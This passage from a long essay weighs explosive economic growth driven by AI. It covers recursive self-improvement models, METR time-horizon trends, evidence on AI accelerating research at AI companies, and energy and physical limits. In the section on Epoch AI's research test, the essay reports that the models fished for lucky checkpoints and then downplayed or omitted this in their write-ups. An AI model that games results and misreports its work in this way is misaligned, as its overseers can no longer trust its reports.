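Regulation could prevent explosive growth in one country. Benjamin Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist being replaced, and notes that most people live in countries that have not managed to adopt existing technology. To prevent explosive growth worldwide, governments would have to agree on limits and enforce them for decades, while AI became cheaper to train and the rewards for breaking the agreement grew. Davidson argues that a single permissive region would be enough for explosive growth. If a region with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would produce half of the world's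 output after about 20 years, provided it could get enough chips, energy and materials.

Erdil and Besiroglu also cite Britain's failed attempts between the 1780s and 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading to people who want it. It is weaker evidence on whether governments can restrict a technology their own citizens fear. Regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, but a delay could last decades.

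Slow adoption is the most likely source of delay. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the first successful prototypes. New technology also needs new infrastructure, as when airports replaced stables. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12% a year. That would not count as explosive, although it would exceed the roughly 10% a year that China sustained for long periods during its boom, when growth reached 15% in the best years.

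The delay might not last forever, even if AI stopped improving. Trammell and Korinek point out that wages rise with productivity, so any robot that can do a job at a fixed cost will eventually be cheaper than a person. If wages grow by 2% a year, a robot that now costs ten times as much as a worker would become competitive after about 116 years.

Benjamin Jones found a limited period of explosive growth, such as a decade, more plausible than a century of it. He calculated that a century of 30% annual growth would multiply income 250 billion times, which he considered practically the same as a singularity. A decade at that rate would still make the economy almost 14 times larger.

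## AI that improves AI, and the measured pace of AI progress

Automating the whole economy would take robots and factories as well as software. AI research needs far less physical work, since it is mostly writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results. AI systems might therefore speed up their own development long before they could do physical jobs such as rewiring an old building. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind call it plausible in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that automated research will lead to more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which will automate still more research.

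Faster AI progress would bring forward the date when machines could do most work. But it would not by itself make world output explode, because weak links elsewhere in the economy could still limit growth.

### The condition for acceleration

Ord describes a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in which AI can do AI research as well as people can. In the model, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. It improves according to an equation that Charles Jones developed for technology in general:

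dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. As before, λ allows for duplicated research and β for improvements getting harder to find. If AI does all the research, L equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with C · A gives

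dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so the scale exponent B is λ − β. Progress accelerates towards a singularity if λ is greater than β. If β is greater, progress slows because each improvement adds less research labour than the next one requires.

This condition is stricter than the one for the whole economy, where B was λ − β(1−a). A growing economy also builds more machines, which partly makes up for ideas getting harder to find, but here the number of chips stays the same. If λ is 1 and β is about 3, as estimated for the US economy, B would be about −2 and the loop would die out. If β is instead about 0.2, as estimated for computer chips, B would be about 0.8 and progress would accelerate rapidly. The result therefore depends on how hard it is to keep improving AI software in particular.

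The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the ratio is above 1 as long as effort grows less than sixfold a year. Companies cannot multiply their skilled staff by six every year for long, so the ratio appears well above 1 if only people count as effort. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that counts too, the ratio is lower, and the feedback loop might stall once the supply of chips stopped growing.

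In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on those estimates would have attributed too much of the progress to chips and too little to software. The larger role of software makes a feedback loop based on software alone more plausible. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the software gains may have depended on having many chips for experiments.

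Small differences in β matter a lot near the threshold. Suppose that λ is 1, the number of chips stays constant, and efficiency starts out growing sixfold a year.

| β | B | Efficiency after 2.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0 | About 150 times the starting level |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 32 times the starting level |

Ord warns that existing measurements of AI are too rough to tell such cases apart. He also points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. In the model, more efficient software lets developers run more copies of the same AI researcher. Real developers would also try to make each copy smarter, so the model might understate how fast AI could improve.

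### The blow-up test

In this model, all superexponential growth leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from the assumption that progress depends on a fixed power of A. He replaces the power with any function f, so that dA/dt = f(A), and works out how long A takes to become infinite. At each level, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

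If the integral is finite, there is a singularity after a time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f must also stay above zero, or growth would stall before then.

Suppose A starts at 1 and time is measured in years. If f(A) is A, every doubling takes 0.69 years, so A never reaches infinity. If f(A) is A², the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so A reaches infinity after one year.

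Growth at A · log(A) lies between these cases. The proportional growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit as A increases, so growth is superexponential. But the time needed to reach a given level grows with log(log(A)), which also has no limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after 0.69 years, 10,000 after 1.39 years and 100 million after 2.08 years. The number of zeros doubles every 0.69 years, which is double-exponential growth.

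Ord gives an example of how this could happen. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log(A) because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work, total progress is proportional to A · log(A). Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.

Only a narrow range of functions behaves this way. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 brings the singularity back, while ideas getting harder to find could easily slow growth to an exponential or less. Ord says this narrow range would be little more than an interesting footnote if AI really improved continuously.

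### Generation time

In a differential equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but real AI development happens in cycles. A company builds a model, the model helps build its successor, and the improvement feeds back into research only after that. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

Suppose each cycle takes a year and adds f(A) to A. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. With yearly cycles, A instead reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. A is finite on every date because there have been finitely many cycles, each adding a finite amount. This is true for any f, however fast it grows, as long as cycles have a minimum length. Roodman's point that adoption delays keep output finite rests on similar reasoning.

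A singularity therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time. If Tₙ is the length of cycle n and ΔAₙ is the improvement it brings, Ord's theorem states that a singularity occurs if and only if

- the sum of all the cycle lengths, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite, and
- the sum of all the improvements, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, is infinite.

A singularity requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time, so the cycles must shorten fast enough. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length is infinite, and there is no singularity even if each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If cycle n lasts 1/n^1.01 instead, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if each cycle adds only 1/n to A.

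These examples also show that we can learn little from the theorem about growth before the end, and that a process without a singularity can be more dangerous than one with a singularity. If the first cycle takes a year and A starts at 1, A reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years in the process without a singularity. In the other process this takes about a century, and A stays small for most of that time.

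The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the best-known example of shrinking cycles in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the research that doubles computing speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later noticed that speeds need not double each generation for the total time to be finite. If machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, the cycles take 2, 0.5, 0.22 years and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the sum is infinite.

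Chips cannot improve this way in practice. Each doubling of chip density has needed more researchers and capital than the last, and factories take time to build. Suppose that no cycle in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months. After 3.75 years computers would be 16 times as fast as at the start, and from then on they would get 16 times faster every year, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

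Ord thinks it very likely that each round of improvement has some minimum time. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through tasks, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out quickly unless the model itself also improved.

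### From human speed to a plateau

Ord expects growth to go through several phases if each development cycle improves AI by a constant factor and cycles have a minimum length. While people do all the research, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human work. As AI takes over more of the research, cycles get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once cycles reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but at the faster pace of machines. Eventually AI approaches some limit, perhaps of its training data, its hardware or intelligence itself, and progress levels off in an S-curve.

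During the accelerating phase, the data could fit a hyperbola well even though the curve would later level off. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months might also look like the start of a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, AI's capabilities would grow faster than any exponential and never become infinite.

Doubling times can shrink towards zero even if every cycle takes the same time, as long as each cycle brings a larger improvement. They therefore do not show whether the cycles are getting shorter, so Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Release dates are a poor substitute. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but developers can start work on a new model before finishing its predecessor, and the interval does not show how much the older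 model contributed to the new one.

### The growth of time horizons

The most widely used measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for its original data, which cover 2019 to 2025. Progress seems to have sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time.

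The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that allowed at most one more doubling after June 2025, and progress has since passed that limit.

METR has changed its tasks over time. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. The November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figures of one hour and 27 hours therefore come from different tests. Compared directly, they imply a doubling time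 of 4.2 months.

The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The central estimates imply a doubling time of two months. If the Opus 4.5 figure is correct, the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with doubling times from three weeks to two and a half years. Fitting a trend to many models gives a much more reliable doubling time than comparing two.

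*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how errors in the human times affect the results. It found that a plausible systematic error could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all time horizons by the same amount does not affect how fast they double, but a bias that grew with task length would. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, for example, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and time horizons would have grown faster than reported.

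Tasks that take humans longer are also not always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so it cannot explain why time horizons have grown faster since. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend itself.

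### Exponential or faster?

If doubling times have fallen from seven months to 3.6, growth has been faster than a single exponential, but the data do not show what kind of curve it now follows.

A rough calculation shows that the same figures can fit either a singularity or a one-time speed-up. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Reaching 27 hours in November 2026 took 8.7 doublings in 44 months. If the growth rate followed a hyperbola, with the doubling time falling from seven months at the start to 3.6 months at the end, the scale exponent would be about 0.11 and the time horizon would become infinite around October 2030. A single switch from the seven-month doubling time to the 3.6-month one in about May 2025 would fit equally well, but the time horizon in October 2030 would then be about 230,000 hours, or 115 years of full-time work. Neither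 the date of the singularity nor the 230,000 hours is a forecast, since both come from two points measured on different tasks.

Companies' growing use of reinforcement learning could plausibly explain a single switch to a faster rate. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it works best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models in a setup that recent training has not focused on, but the data were too limited to rule it out. A better training method could raise the growth rate without AI speeding up AI research, much as electrification raised productivity growth. Progress would then continue at the new rate, or slow down as the method's easy gains ran out.

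### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. But Elo is based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds themselves. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which one extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. He thinks nobody can say without such a scale whether AI as a whole is improving exponentially or stalling.

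Ord finds that this problem affects singularities less than it affects growth rates. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between them cannot remove the singularity. The exception is when one measure has a maximum and the other does not.

For example, engineers often measure how long a machine runs between failures. A system that fails once in 100 tasks completes 99% of them, and one that fails once in 1,000 completes 99.9%. When the number of tasks between failures goes to infinity, the success rate only rises to 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure.

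METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. Suppose a model makes mistakes at a constant rate while it works, any mistake ruins the task, and developers reduce the rate by the same amount every year.

| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours of human-equivalent work | Time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 | 0 | Infinite |

The time horizon follows a perfect hyperbola, with the first doubling taking two years and the second taking one, but only because the model makes steadily fewer mistakes. All that happens in year 4 is that the model becomes fully reliable at this kind of task. It might still be unable to learn from experience or have original ideas, because the test doesn't cover those abilities. Another system could also solve harder problems with less computing power.

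Real error rates rarely reach zero, so this argument is about what a singularity in the measure would mean, not a prediction that one will occur. The trend still matters, because a model that could reliably do a year's software work would be very useful for AI research. But even if time horizons were confirmed to be growing hyperbolically, that would not be evidence of unlimited intelligence, let alone unlimited output.

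### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Software efficiency and time horizons measure how fast AI is improving, but not how much of the improvement AI itself causes. The best evidence on that comes from inside AI companies, and much of it is secret.

METR examined internal data at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Newsroom America, its study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody else can check the estimate, but it is better than an outsider's guess because it comes from people who saw the data.

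In September 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose what to study and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest.

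The difference between work done and progress made fits the model. If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a person's, research labour would have quadrupled, but with a λ of 0.5 that would only double the rate of progress. The agent's day is probably worth less, because agents do many tasks that researchers would not otherwise have bothered with.

AI also does worse on real research work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a time horizon of very roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap if the required success rate is 80%. He puts the time horizon for work inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes,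 while benchmark scores for the same model imply one 33 times as long. He also finds that the time horizon for this work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

Naam is right that a benchmark with clear instructions and automatic scoring overstates what AI can do in a messy workplace. His 80% figures are a less reliable measure of the size of that gap, because some tasks that people delegate may be impossible or badly described. If 15% of them were, even a perfect agent could succeed at most 85% of the time, and an 80% standard would make it look very weak. The benchmark figures are also partly extrapolated from a different index.

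### Is the loop strong enough?

A doubling of the pace of AI progress would not by itself show that the loop of AI improving AI will accelerate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and considers what METR's findings imply for each. He measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The first link is from more capable AI to more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour.

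More labour must then increase total research effort, even though the supply of chips for experiments has not sped up as much. On a strict weak-link view, extra labour should have made little difference, so Davidson takes the twofold speed-up as evidence against it. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could become the main constraint later. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers could not discover them without more chips.

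Finally, more research effort must produce more capable AI. Davidson has become slightly more optimistic about this link, since some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which proved unexpectedly productive. But he points out that the same speed-up cannot count fully as evidence for every link, because the more of it came from AI labour, the less of it came from research becoming more productive.

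He concludes that AI will probably automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but that whether progress then accelerates "could go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. His conclusion depends on a report whose main evidence is redacted, so it is useful for showing what would have to be true for the loop to work, but it does not independently support the loop.

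### Tests of AI as a researcher

Epoch AI has tried to test AI's research ability directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models had to invent a better way of training AI. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret them without internet access.

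On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training considerably, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%. The model also seems to have copied existing methods. Claude Fable 5 found nothing that clearly improved performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. This weakens the loop of AI improving AI, but would not show up in a measure of capability. If people have to check every result, the time they have for checking limits how fast the loop can run.

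Two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. For these models, the difficulty therefore lies in implementing the idea as well as in coming up with it.

The experiment covers a single invention, and many human researchers would also fail to match a particular successful paper with the same resources. Owen and Bye write that progress has been exceptionally fast and that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result is good evidence that the models tested could not reliably do a whole research project alone, but we can infer little from it about how long that will remain true.

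Other tests show a similar gap between well-defined work and judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. METR does rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. On coding and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested.

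The loop in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues requires AI to do all the research, and today's AI does only part of it. As long as people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, doubling the efficiency of AI software less than doubles the effective research labour, so the feedback is weaker than λ and β alone imply. The feedback will get stronger as AI takes over those tasks, and the improvement on METR's design tests suggests that it has started to. Even a loop that never accelerates could have large effects. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's progress.

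## Physical limits on fast growth

However good AI becomes at research, an economy still needs energy, materials and time to build things. Physics limits how large an economy can get and how fast it can expand. How much these limits constrain steep growth depends on how far away they are.

### Energy and sunlight

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average rate of about 19 terawatts (TW), or trillion watts. About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth, which reflects roughly 30% of it and absorbs the other 122,000 TW. The absorbed sunlight is about 6,400 times the energy people use, so energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to match it.

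If energy use grew in step with output, it would close this gap in about 297 years at 3% annual growth, or in about 33 years at 30%. The number of doublings is the same at either rate.

Solar power on Earth has a much lower limit than this. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by the researcher Damon Binder on how fast an automated economy could grow, estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6,000 TW, about 320 times today's energy use. Nobody would want to cover every farm, forest and city, but using half the land would leave room for only one fewer doubling of energy use.

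### Waste heat

Nuclear power and fossil fuels do not depend on today's sunlight, but they run into a different limit. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. If people add heat equal to a fraction x of the absorbed sunlight, the planet warms until

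new temperature/old temperature = (1 + x)^(1/4)

Today's energy use equals about 0.016% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the surface by roughly 0.01°C. At 1% the warming would be about 0.7°C, and at 100% it would be about 54°C, on top of today's average surface temperature of about 15°C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air would add to these figures. The warming comes from the heat released by energy use, not from carbon dioxide, so fusion power would cause it too. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

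The table assumes that energy use starts at 19 TW and grows as fast as output.

| Level of energy use | Multiple of today's | Doublings | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 64 | 6 | 141 | 16 |
| Solar panels on all land | 320 | 8.3 | 195 | 22 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,400 | 12.6 | 297 | 33 |
| The sun's entire output | 20 trillion | 44 | 1,036 | 117 |

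Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* concludes from similar arithmetic that growth in energy use will end within a century or two at the latest. That seems about right for an economy that grows at today's pace and stays on Earth. An economy that expanded its industry into space would have much more room to grow, but it would first have to build that industry there.

### Growth without more energy

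Output can also grow without using more energy. The Energy Institute reports that energy demand rose sixfold over the past 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold. Output per unit of energy therefore rose about 2.3-fold, or 1.1% a year.

How much efficiency gains would help during explosive growth depends on what causes them. If efficiency keeps improving by 1.1% a year whatever the economy does, 30% growth would reach the limit of absorbed sunlight after 35 years instead of 33. If efficiency rises with output, in the same ratio as over the past 75 years, growth would reach the limit after 49 years. By then output would be about 400,000 times today's, and each unit of energy would have to support 63 times as much output as it does now.

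Better machines alone could not deliver a 63-fold gain. Scientific American puts the remaining scope for efficiency at about a factor of two. The Energy Institute's review says that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, which would allow at most a factor of three. The rest would have to come from people spending more of their money on things that need little energy, such as software or live music. This shift can be large, but people will always need some food, heating and transport. If the energy supply stopped growing, energy could limit growth in the rest of the economy.

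*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues against relying on the rising efficiency of chips to escape physical limits. Physics sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer bound, and the paper argues that real computers cannot reach it even in theory. Today's computers are still far above it. By the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a current AI server uses about 4 × 10^−13 joules per operation, some 140 million times the minimum for one bit at room temperature. An operation involves many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but it probably still leaves room for large gains.

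Data centres are still using more energy despite efficiency gains. They used about 788 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. That is 2.4% of the world's electricity and about 0.5% of its total energy supply. If their energy use grew by 25% a year, close to the recent pace, in 24 years they would need as much energy as the whole world uses today.

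### Why 2% growth cannot last ten thousand years

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes a more general argument that does not depend on energy. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

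Assuming access to the whole galaxy is generous, because it is roughly 100,000 light-years across and nobody could reach most of it within 8,200 years. Even if people spread out in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they had reached would grow only with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, that volume would be growing by 0.3% a year, and the rate would keep falling. Expansion into space therefore cannot support exponential growth in the long run, however slow that growth is.

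Some readers objected that economic value does not have to come from atoms, because people can keep finding better ways to use the same materials. In his reply, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky agrees that this is possible in theory. He imagines a person for whom every second of a year is worth as much as the world's current annual output. If every atom in the galaxy were such a person, an economy growing at 2% would reach their total value in about 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better. He writes that his argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof", but he sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to continue that long.

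This argument convincingly shows that the present is an unusual period in human history, whether growth speeds up or slows down from here, because growth of 2% a year or more can last at most about 82 more centuries. But it does not show that anything will change soon. Another thousand years of 2% growth would make the economy 400 million times larger, which is still far below the limit set by atoms.

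The argument also does not show which way growth will go. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possibilities. He thinks a gradual slowdown is not the most likely outcome, but he bases this on past accelerations in growth and on what AI might do, not on the number of atoms. That number only limits how long an explosion could last. He calculates that the economy would reach the limit within about 250 years if it doubled every year, and within 20 years if it doubled every month.

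### When growth uses up its own inputs

Roodman shows that an economy facing a physical ceiling could rise steeply and then collapse, rather than level off gently like a logistic curve. He adds natural resources to one of his simulated economies, which otherwise grows slowly for a long time and then grows explosively. His definition of natural resources covers everything nature provides, such as all the oil in the ground, not just the reserves that companies have found.

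In the simulation, resources start out plentiful and slowly increase, because sunlight keeps renewing the living world. This initially helps growth, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier than it does without resources. But production also uses up resources, and as output surges during the take-off, it consumes them much faster than nature can replace them. The stock of resources plunges, and output falls too because production depends on them. The simulation can therefore match the acceleration of the past without output reaching infinity.

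Roodman hopes that this scenario is unrealistic. He notes that each unit of output in the simulation does the same damage forever, whereas real people would respond to shortages, for example by switching to clean energy and using some of it to purify water or store carbon. He therefore advises reading the result "directionally", as a sign that such an economy tends to move away from steady growth, not as a forecast of utopia or disaster.

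### How fast factories could copy themselves

Limits on how fast an economy can grow could matter sooner than limits on how large it can get. A fully automated economy could build its own workers, but it would still have to make the steel, power stations and machine tools. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that physical output could then double about once a year, even with no new technology beyond the automation itself.

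Binder bases his estimate on the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and on other tables that show what buildings and equipment each industry owns. He uses them to calculate which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest if it reinvested everything it made. If factories worth $100 million could produce $60 million of new factories a year, after replacing whatever wore out, they would grow by 60% a year.

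*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the obstacles one at a time. The table shows the results for factories that run continuously except for necessary downtime.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 0.9 |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 1.0 |
| Also delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 2.2 |

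Even the last row means growth of about 38% a year. Robots make little difference because they pay for themselves in about six weeks, assuming, as Binder does, that each costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. Oil is a bigger problem, since building enough capital for an economy four times the size would use up most of the reserves. Running on solar power and batteries instead would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5, before counting the later obstacles in the table.

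These figures describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with 1% in the United States today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the shift to that mix would take, using energy production as a guide to the size of the economy. If construction takes half a year and the economy invests half its output, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Growth would average about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second, so it would become explosive only after several years, even if full automation arrived all at once.

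Binder estimates what the machines could produce, but growth in physical output is not the same as growth in gross world product (GWP). He deliberately does not convert one into the other because prices would change so much. If machines and metals became extremely cheap, doubling their quantity might add little to the value of output, much as huge gains in farming now add little. His estimate is therefore good evidence that factories and power stations need not limit growth to a few percent a year, but it does not show that GWP would double every year.

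It also assumes that investors, planners and governments allow the build-out. Karnofsky started the project behind the series, and Binder works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where Roodman and Davidson did their work. Agreement among the four is therefore weaker support than agreement among unconnected researchers.

### What robot makers could manage first

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examine how fast ordinary engineers and workers could scale up robot production from today's factories. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and that production was doubling every six months from a very small base. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, was doubling every eight years.

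They also looked at what happened when demand suddenly jumped. American fighter plane production grew by 25% a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, then grew 2.8-fold each year. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with enormous government funding.

New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If every suitable reducer now produced went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand rose sharply at the end of 2027, production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

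Ten million robots working almost around the clock could put in as many hours as about 44 million people, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce. So the first few years of a robot boom would probably not transform world output. The estimate leaves out robots that help build more robots, which Binder's faster growth depends on, so it is a better guide to how the boom would start than to how fast it could eventually go.

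### Could an economy double in weeks?

Hanson's growth modes imply that the next economy might double every few weeks. Energy provides one test of whether this is physically possible. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to pay back the energy that went into it. An economy running on such panels cannot grow faster than they can repay their own energy, so

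maximum growth rate ≤ 1/energy payback time

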